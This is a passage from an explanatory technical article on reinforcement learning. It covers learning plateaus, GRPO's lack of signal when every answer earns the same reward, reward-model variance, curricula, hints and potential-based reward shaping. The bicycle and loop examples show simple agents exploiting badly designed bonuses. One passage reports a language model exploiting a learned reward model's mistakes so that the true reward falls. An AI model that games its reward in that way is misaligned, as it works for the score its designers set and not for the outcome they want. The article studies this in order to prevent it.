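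That objective is easier to optimise, but the policy that maximises it may not earn the highest average reward. If the logged data covered the three actions of the worked example equally and the rewards served as the weights, the best policy for the new objective would take the best action 56 per cent of the time and the second-best 44 per cent, for an average reward of 0.91. Aouali and Sakhi nevertheless found that, with very many actions, optimising such objectives often produced better policies than optimising more accurate estimates of the reward.

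### Learning one thing at a time

When a task has several parts, the agent may learn them one after another, with long periods of little improvement in between. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) attribute these plateaus to two conditions. Progress on one part must interfere with progress on another, as can happen when the parts share network weights, and the agent must learn little from the parts it does badly.

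Their smallest example has two situations, each with a different correct action. Let J₁ and J₂ be the agent's probabilities of choosing correctly in each, and let f = J(1 − J). The two situations share one parameter that favours the same action in both. Under the exact policy gradient, the probabilities change at the rates

dJ₁/dt = 2f₁² − f₁f₂ and dJ₂/dt = 2f₂² − f₁f₂.

If J₁ = 0.3 and J₂ = 0.05, the first rate is 0.078 and the second is −0.005, so the agent improves in the first situation and gets worse in the second. Both trends continue as long as f₁ is more than twice f₂.

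Once the agent has almost mastered the first situation, f₁ is close to zero and no longer holds J₂ back. But f₂ is also tiny, because the agent rarely makes the correct choice in the second situation and so rarely earns the reward. With J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01, total performance rises about 640 times more slowly than when both are 0.5. When the researchers used eight situations, each plateau took exponentially longer to leave than the one before.

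Removing either condition removed the plateaus. Separate networks prevented the interference. Training on random actions, or directly on the correct answers, broke the link between poor performance and slow learning. Even replacing a tenth of the policy with random actions lets the agent still learn from a part of the task it has almost stopped getting right.

This kind of stall can look like a permanent trap if training ends too soon. To identify it, Schaul and colleagues recommend plotting performance on each part separately, or looking for steps in the learning curves of individual runs. One can then retrain with separate networks or a fixed set of data to see whether the plateaus disappear. The researchers suspect that some plateaus in Atari games arise this way, for example in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where an agent must learn both to avoid ghosts and to eat them, but they did not test this. They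 also note that many complex tasks show no such plateaus.

### Strict and lax criteria for success

A designer can shorten an early plateau by making the reward easier to earn, but this can make the final policy worse. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect in a model simple enough to solve. The agent makes a series of two-way decisions, each with a correct answer, and finds out only at the end whether it has earned the reward. Its policy is a single layer of weights, and its decisions don't affect what it sees next.

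With 13 decisions per episode, an agent that guesses gets all of them right once in 8,192 episodes. If ten correct decisions are enough, it succeeds in about 4.6 per cent of episodes and starts learning much sooner. But the update reinforces every decision in a successful episode, including up to three wrong ones. Patel and colleagues found that the fewer correct decisions they required, the faster the agent learned at first and the less accurate it was in the end.

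The researchers saw the same pattern in a modified version of the video game *Bossfight*, where the agent has to dodge projectiles for a set time. Agents that trained with four lives learned faster at first, but agents that trained with one life eventually overtook them when the researchers tested both with one life. The networks of the agents that trained with one life also gave more weight to the projectiles. A similar trade-off appeared in *Pong*.

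Penalising failed episodes also speeds up early learning, because the agent gets a signal before its first success. But if the penalty is too large, learning can settle on a second, poor policy, and from a random start it nearly always does. A likely reason is that the penalty falls on correct decisions too. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time fails three-quarters of its 13-decision episodes, and about 87 per cent of the decisions in those failed episodes are correct.

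One way to avoid some of this conflict is to start with short episodes and lengthen them as the agent improves. The reward is then easy to earn at first, even though the agent must still get every decision right. In the model, Patel and colleagues calculated the best length at each stage of training, and this schedule did better than any fixed length they tried.

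## Language models: no learning when every answer gets the same reward

Like Patel and colleagues' agent, a language model that solves maths problems gets a reward only at the end of a series of decisions. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. When the answer is complete, a program gives a reward of 1 if the result matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't.

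### Comparing answers within a group

PPO needs a critic, which is expensive to train for a large language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without one. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

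Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38.

If the eight answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes 0/0. Standard programs then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the reward contributes nothing to the update.

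If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same reward is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

The table is symmetrical, so the model also learns nothing from 92 per cent of its groups of eight when it gets a question right 99 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the model has to write about 100 answers, in groups of eight, to get one group it can learn from.

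Both ends of the table, where every answer is wrong or every answer is right, matter in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each of 17,000 problems, and every attempt failed on more than half of them. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of questions for which every sampled answer was right kept rising during training. As a result, fewer and fewer questions in each batch affected the model.

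*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. The remedy was an easier task, a gradual increase in difficulty and a check before training that some questions drew both right and wrong answers. *SCOPE-RL* defines a measure suited to this check, the share of questions whose answers differ in reward. When that share is low and rewards are right-or-wrong, an average reward near 1 means the model has little left to learn, and an average near 0 means it can't start learning.

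The model's weights may still change when every answer gets the same reward, because many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a small maths model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. When the researchers trained on these problems, the KL penalty dominated the updates.

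### When the exact gradient is small too

Sampling more answers helps to find a rare success, but the gradient may be tiny even when it is exact. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for an input x,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L κ(x) σ(x)^(2/3)

Here V is the expected reward, L is the answer's length in tokens, and κ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the answers the model would give. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100, however far V is from its best value. A similar bound applies to PPO.

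The one-choice softmax example shows why. If a single answer is right and the model gives it with probability p, the gradient on its logit is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. Supervised training, which raises the log-probability of a known right answer, gives a gradient of 1 − p. At p = 0.0001, the two gradients are about 0.0001 and 0.9999.

Razin and colleagues sought to rule out poor exploration as the explanation by using classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate every gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their predictions for each example over several labels. Then, for some examples, they rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, but supervised training learned them quickly.

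The researchers also looked at seven text-generation datasets, three of which had many inputs whose reward was low and varied little. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about stories, the initial standard deviation of an input's reward had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed that reward, compared with 0.05 for supervised training. Adam doesn't solve this problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so inputs with small gradients still contribute little compared with the others.

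### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. But scores of 0.50 and 0.51 rank a pair just as correctly as scores of 0 and 1, even though the smaller gap gives the learner a much weaker training signal.

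Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is again over the model's own initial answers. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while an almost entirely inaccurate one can allow fast progress. The inaccurate one only has to score one good answer far above everything else, provided the model already gives that answer often enough. This second proof assumes that every complete answer has its own adjustable logit, which no real language model has.

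In their main experiment, the researchers used a large existing reward model in place of people's true preferences. They trained five smaller reward models on its judgments, varying how many of the training answers came from the language model being taught. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale, so the variances in the table are comparable.

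| Reward used to train the language model | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all examples from the model itself | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, half from the model itself | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, none from the model itself | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and could fall as the language model exploited their mistakes.

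After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. These figures come from at most seven reward functions, including one that the researchers built to be accurate but slow to train with, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Their training method also didn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so it might be slowed less by a reward model whose scores are merely close together.

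High reward variance isn't enough to improve the true reward either. Among four publicly available reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest variance for every language model tested. Training with it also produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. In a group of 64 with 32 right answers, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. With one right answer, the standard deviation is 0.124, so the division multiplies them by about eight. A group with 63 right answers gets the same large multiplier, even though the model has almost mastered the question.

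*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. It also identifies a length bias: GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, which weakens the penalty per token for long wrong answers. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. In the paper's experiments, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about the same. Because the method changes two things at once and mainly affects length, these results are little evidence that the difficulty bias was limiting accuracy.

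Removing the division can do harm when a model has several rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format. Without the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got the format right 0 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent under ordinary GRPO. This is probably because the correctness reward has a much wider range. When a group's answers are equally correct, the division magnifies small differences in format. Without it, those differences have little effect compared with differences in correctness in other groups.

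Ordinary GRPO also has difficulty with several rewards because it adds them up before normalising. Suppose the model writes two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better answer meets both goals in the second case. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. It then normalises the advantages over the whole batch to keep their overall size stable.

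They also suggest that GDPO recovers a signal when all the answers have the same total reward but earned it in different ways. However, their formula gives no signal in their example, in which two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so each answer's two scores add up to zero.

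GDPO's gains were modest in tool calling, where over five runs it raised accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent for a larger one. In a maths task with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 per cent on a competition test with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO's advantage came mostly from avoiding a loss. Under both methods, the model learned to earn the easy length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Under GRPO, correctness recovered but declined again after about 400 steps.

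### Dropping uniform groups or inventing a signal for them

*DAPO* keeps sampling questions until it fills the batch with groups that each contain both right and wrong answers. Adding this step raised the system's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *DAPO* added it last, after four other changes had raised the score from 30 to 42, so the gain might be different without them.

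This filter makes each update more informative but doesn't help with questions the model never solves. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter also biases training towards questions of middling difficulty, though plain GRPO has much the same bias because groups with uniform rewards contribute nothing there either. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of answers per question, which gives the model more chances to solve hard questions.

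Another way to avoid wasted groups is to reuse questions that recently produced mixed results. *Prompt replay* (2026) found that this greatly reduced the number of uniform groups and made accuracy rise faster at first. Accuracy then levelled off and ordinary training caught up, so the reuse saved time but did not lead to a better final model.

Some methods try to learn from uniform groups directly. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one, RL-ZVP, that builds advantages from how uncertain the model was about each token. A cruder approach adds k imaginary wrong answers to a group of G right ones, which gives each right answer an advantage of

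√[ k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) ]

With G = 8, this is 0.33 for one imaginary answer and 0.97 for eight. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the effect and reports that larger advantages did not improve performance. That makes sense, because the imaginary answers strengthen all the real ones equally and contain no information about which is better.

### Partial credit

Programming tasks offer a natural way to distinguish between wrong answers, because a wrong program can still pass some of its tests. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this on puzzles written in a programming language they had invented, so that the model could not have already seen solutions. A four-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and failed all 12,800, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02 per cent.

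The model did not improve when it was rewarded only for passing every test. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of its programs passing every test. A complete solution still earned the highest reward, so the best policy under this reward was the right one, but the model had settled on programs that were only partly correct.

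Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent. It then rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole set of test puzzles. The batch size of 768 answers helps explain the long wait. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, there are about three complete solutions in every four batches on average, which is rare but enough to learn from. At 0.01 per cent, there is about one in every 13 batches.

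Partial credit is harder to give when no tests exist. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Two of the methods they tried score each step of an answer by completing the answer from that step several times and checking how often the result is right. If every completion fails, every step has the same score, so the dense rewards these methods are meant to provide are also zero.

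The researchers then let stronger models complete the answers. Between 50 and 60 per cent of steps received a non-zero signal, but the model being trained still failed and often began repeating characters. A step that helps a stronger model may be useless to a weaker model that can't continue from it. A method that encourages varied answers also failed.

### Easier problems first

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by changing the training questions so that half the graphs were smaller, with five branches of five nodes. The model then learned to solve the large graphs too. Much of this came from direct transfer, because a model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65 per cent of the large ones.

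Adding graphs that were too easy didn't work. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When their paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases the average training reward stopped rising at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the questions and none of the hard half. Mixing all the available sizes did work, so the researchers recommend it when the right difficulty is unknown.

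Qu and colleagues found the opposite with maths problems. They trained a model on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 that it already solved about 30 per cent of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first but ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on them alone. Mixing in problems with a 60 per cent success rate had an even worse effect. The researchers attribute this to ray interference, the effect Schaul and colleagues described, in which progress on what the agent already does well slows its progress on the rest.

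The two results are compatible if easy problems help only when the model learns something from them that the hard ones need. A small graph requires the same search as a large one, whereas two maths problems may have little in common. When Qu and colleagues paired one hard problem with a closely related easy one, the interference was weaker, although training on the hard problem alone was still faster. Another difference is that ordinary training eventually solved about 6 per cent of their hard problems, so the model could sometimes start from a lucky success, which never happened on the large graphs.

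### Hints and supervised training

Choosing tokens more randomly rarely produces a right answer that is thousands of tokens long. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, an entropy bonus made the model's choices increasingly random but did not increase the number of hard problems it could solve. Training the model to maximise the chance of at least one success in several attempts did worse than ordinary training.

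Their own method, POPE, gives the model the opening of a human solution and tells it to build on that. The model trains on problems with and without these hints, and what it learns with the hints carries over to the same problems without them. A model trained with POPE solved about 10 per cent more of the hard problems than one trained the ordinary way. On new competition problems, it solved 58 per cent in a single attempt, up from 48 per cent before this training.

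*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) offers some support for this approach. With hints in the prompt, a model that had solved none of 98 maths problems solved 78 of them at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9 per cent. This test involved no training, so it shows that hints can produce the mixed groups GRPO needs, but not that the model keeps the ability once the hints are removed. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) found that training with GRPO on problems that the model had failed 64 times brought little or no improvement, so it reformulates those problems instead.

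Supervised training on correct answers avoids the need to find a first success. In their 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues used NarrativeQA to compare it with common adjustments to reinforcement learning. The table shows the best of the three settings they tried for each adjustment.

| Method | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| With a higher learning rate | 0.053 |
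| With more random sampling | 0.077 |
| With an entropy bonus | 0.080 |
| After supervised training | 0.537 |

The supervised phase could be short. With 40 per cent of the usual steps and 1 per cent of the labelled examples, reinforcement learning still reached 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after the full phase. These were small models from before 2021, but the explanation also applies to larger ones, because a few examples may make the right kind of answer likely enough for rewards to vary.

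### Can a model learn what it could never do?

Sun, Cao and colleagues' puzzles are good evidence that it can, at least with a suitable sequence of rewards. Other evidence is weaker because a model that fails 64 times may still have a small chance of success. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) used two software tasks that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, and trained the model on its own reviews of its failed attempts. After 40 updates, the model succeeded 1.75 per cent of the time on one task and 3.29 per cent on the other. But a model with those success rates from the start would have failed all 64 attempts about 32 per cent of the time on the first task and 12 per cent on the second, so the initial failures don't establish that training improved the model.

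On ordinary collections of problems, reinforcement learning seems to improve a model's reliability more than it extends what the model can do. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) found the largest gains on problems that the model had solved less than 20 per cent of the time, but 10 of the 156 problems were unsolved both before and after training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared original and trained models on physics problems, with eight attempts per problem. The original models solved 85 per cent of the problems that the trained models solved, and the trained models solved 83 per cent of those that the originals solved, so training gained about as many problems as it lost.

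## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

When an agent rarely finds the reward by chance, an obvious remedy is to reward it for getting closer. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a distant goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

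Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a row of four positions and a goal. The move into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each earlier move towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect an unlimited reward this way, and reaching the goal would only stop it from collecting more. With discounting, the loop has a finite value, and the goal is still the better choice if the discount factor γ is below about 0.995, so whether the bonus does harm can depend on γ.

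### The invariance theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In a discounted task that never ends, adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any bounded Φ, even a badly misleading one.

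To see why, add up the extra rewards over n steps, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. As n grows, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes the agent's return from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Each Q-value in a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same. As Klassen notes, every policy's values shift in this way, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

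In the corridor from the first section, a reward of 12 for each arrival at site 5 made it worthwhile to shuttle between sites 4 and 5. Suppose the designer instead sets Φ = 12 at site 5 and beyond, and Φ = 0 before it, with γ = 0.99. Moving from site 4 to site 5 now gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, and moving back gives −12. Because the move back comes one step later, its reward is discounted to −11.88, so the shaping rewards for the loop sum to zero.

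On the path from site 4 to 5 to 6, the second move has an extra reward of 11.88 − 12 = −0.12. The discounted total over both moves is 11.76, which matches γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀) = 0.9801 × 12. If the agent continues to the far end and stays there, it loses another 0.12 on every step, and these losses eventually cancel the whole bonus.

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, notes that designers sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the corridor, the agent would then earn 12 − 11.88 = 0.12 from each round trip between sites 4 and 5. That is too little to matter here, but it is a smaller version of the mistake in the bicycle example.

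### In what sense the form is necessary

The theorem also has a converse. If a bonus depends only on the transition and does not have the potential-based form, it changes the best policy in some task, though not necessarily in every task. For example, suppose there is no discounting and the bonus adds up to +1 around some loop. In a task where going around that loop would otherwise give a total reward of −0.5, the bonus raises the total to +0.5, so the agent now gains by going around it.

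A bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own task. For example, a reward of 0.001 for turning left is not potential-based, but it doesn't change the best policy if the best actions are better than the others by a wide enough margin. Bahrpeyma (2026) states in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no form other than potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy for all possible transition probabilities. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is an exception, because it never changes which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

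A designer who knows the task well may therefore have more freedom than the theorem suggests. The potential-based form is most useful when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner with a table can get the same effect without any extra rewards. Imagine two learners. The first starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with Q(s,a) = Φ(s) and receives only the original reward. After the same experience, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

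r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

If the second learner's estimates are higher by Φ in every state, its correction is proportional to

r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)].

The two expressions are equal, so the estimates, which differ by Φ(s) at the start, still differ by Φ(s) after every update. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax agents choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, so both learners behave the same way. The result also holds for Sarsa, which resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action it takes next.

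Shaping therefore gives the learner a first guess, which experience then overwrites. The guess can leave the best policy unchanged and still not help the agent find it. In the corridor, setting Φ = 12 beyond site 4 amounts to guessing that those sites are worth 12. But the near end is worth 100, and once the agent has learned this, moving back towards it from site 4 looks worth about 96, so the bonus is far too small to draw the agent onwards.

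Now suppose Φ equals the true value of each site, which rises from about 452 at site 0 to 500 at site 10. When the agent tries staying at site 0, its estimate for that action falls to 1 + 0.99 × 452, or about 449. Moving right still has an estimate of 452, so the agent leaves. The same happens whenever it tries a wrong move further along, and it soon reaches the far end. For this reason, Klassen and Parr both recommend a potential close to the true optimal values.

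If the guess can't be accurate, it may be better to guess too high. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent may need exponentially long to find a goal when its initial Q-values are below the true ones. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

In practice, designers have to use rough estimates of the true values. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 experiments in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent d squares from the goal needs about d/0.8 steps, so a reasonable potential is −d/0.8. In another grid, the agent has to pick up four flags in order before reaching the goal. The potential there is based on how much of the journey remains, estimated from the number of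 flags collected.

### Learning faster from the same data

Better starting estimates can also help when they don't influence exploration. In *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues used a version of Mountain Car with a penalty of 1 per step. Several learners, each with a different potential, trained on the same stream of data. The car chose its actions at random throughout training, regardless of the learners' estimates, and the researchers regularly tested each learner's greedy policy.

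The table gives the average number of steps per test episode over 1,000 runs. Fewer steps are better. "Early" and "late" are the first and last fifths of a 100-episode run.

| Potential | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 785 | 185 |
| Higher further to the right | 379 | 290 |
| Higher further up the slope | 594 | 182 |
| Vote between the two shaped learners | 331 | 180 |

The early gains must come from faster learning, since all the learners had the same experience. Without shaping, information about the goal has to spread backwards from state to state. With a potential, each update is informative from the start.

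The rightward potential helped most at first, even though the car has to back away from the goal before it can climb. By the end of the run, the learner using this potential was behind the one without shaping. The theorem guarantees that both learners have the same best policy, but it doesn't limit how long they take to find it.

A neural network has no table to fill with starting values, so adding shaping rewards may be more practical. But Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds exactly for a neural network, as with constant shifts. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory this should make no difference.

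### What happens when episodes end

The proof relies on the last potential fading away, which does not happen in a short episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an episode of N steps has a shaped return of

original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

where s_N is the state in which the episode ends. The agent can influence both that state and the time it takes to get there, so the leftover term can change the best policy.

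In his example, the agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the agent prefers the state with no reward. It makes this mistake whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in any state where an episode ends. This can look odd, because it subtracts the agent's accumulated potential from its reward just as it succeeds. In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 would reduce the final reward from 100 to 91. The agent has already received 9 in bonuses, so the total is the same as without shaping.

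Removing the shaping reward from the last move, as Grześ had proposed in earlier work, is not enough, because the sum then stops one step sooner and leaves the potential of the second-last state. Without discounting, the final states may share any constant potential, because it adds the same amount to every completed episode's total reward. With discounting, a nonzero potential can change the best policy even when there is only one goal. If the goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of −2, entering it at γ = 0.99 yields 1 − 1.98 = −0.98, so an agent with no other rewards does better to avoid it.

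A time limit can end an episode in a state the designer didn't expect to be final. Suppose a goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of zero, and the square beside it has a potential of 20. There is no discounting, and the episode stops after 50 steps. If the potential stays at 20 when time runs out, an agent that waits beside the goal ends up 19 better off than one that enters it. Grześ's rule prevents this by requiring the potential to be zero wherever the episode stops. The square can still have a potential of 20 earlier in the episode.

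This assumes that the learner treats the time limit as a true ending, with no reward afterwards. Some programs stop episodes only for convenience and add the estimated value of the last state, as if the task continued. The designer should then keep the normal potential, because shaping has already lowered the learner's estimate for that state by Φ(s). Setting the potential to zero would subtract Φ(s) twice.

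Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in tasks where episodes end, because this acts like a constant potential that never drops to zero.

### Potentials that change or depend on actions

Designers often want to improve the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The shaping reward must use each state's potential at the time the agent occupies that state. Suppose a state's potential rises from 10 to 15 just as the agent arrives. The shaping reward should add 15 on arrival, because it will subtract 15 when the agent leaves. If it adds only 10, the terms no longer cancel.

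Agents such as DDQN make this harder because they store old transitions and learn from them later. Bahrpeyma warns against keeping the old potential for the first state of a stored transition while updating the potential for the second. Recalculating both with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward, but the agent's target then changes whenever the potential does. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose states include those estimates, and it may not hold for the original task.

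A potential can also depend on the action, which lets a designer favor particular actions as well as states. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), and by the same sum, each Q-value falls by Φ(s,a). This amount can differ between actions in the same state, so their ranking may change. Suppose two actions have true Q-values of 5 and 4, and the designer gives the better one a potential of 3 and the other a potential of zero. Their shaped values are 2 and 4, so a greedy agent picks the wrong action. To choose correctly, the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back to each shaped value before comparing them.

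### A method that broke the guarantee

People who give advice usually think in terms of good and bad moves, and they may find it hard to write down a potential. A 2015 method called dynamic potential-based advice, or DPBA, was supposed to convert any advice into a potential automatically. It treats the advice as a reward A(s,a) and learns a function Φ that satisfies

Φ(s,a) = −A(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′).

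Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = A(s,a), so the shaping reward reproduces the advice. The method's inventors argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent doesn't need to add anything back when it chooses an action.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. Shaping lowers a Q-value at time t by the current potential Φₜ(s,a), which is no longer zero after learning has begun. The starting potential Φ₀ is the right correction only for the first state and action the agent meets. The equation for Φ shows that once Φ has settled, the agent receives the advice as an extra reward, so bad advice can change its best policy.

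They tested this on a grid of four squares with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal, and an "expert" who gave the agent 1 for moving away from the goal. Repeatedly stepping away from a square beside the goal and returning has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, compared with 1 for entering the goal. Over 50 runs, DPBA did not converge to the best policy, and more exploration did not help.

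Adding the current potential back fixed this, but it made an agent with good advice learn more slowly than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that Φ becomes increasingly negative for recommended actions. Adding the latest value back therefore subtracts more than the agent gained from the smaller potentials earlier in training, so the agent avoids the actions the expert recommends.

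Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the original reward and Φ from the advice, then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

The minus sign is needed because Φ adds up the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero, after which the advice has no direct effect on the agent's choices. PIES found the best route in the small grid despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, both on a 20×20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart.

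However, the researchers tuned how quickly the advice faded. In the small grid, they removed bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance. A wrong choice should slow learning without changing the final policy, if enough training remains.

### Correcting novelty bonuses

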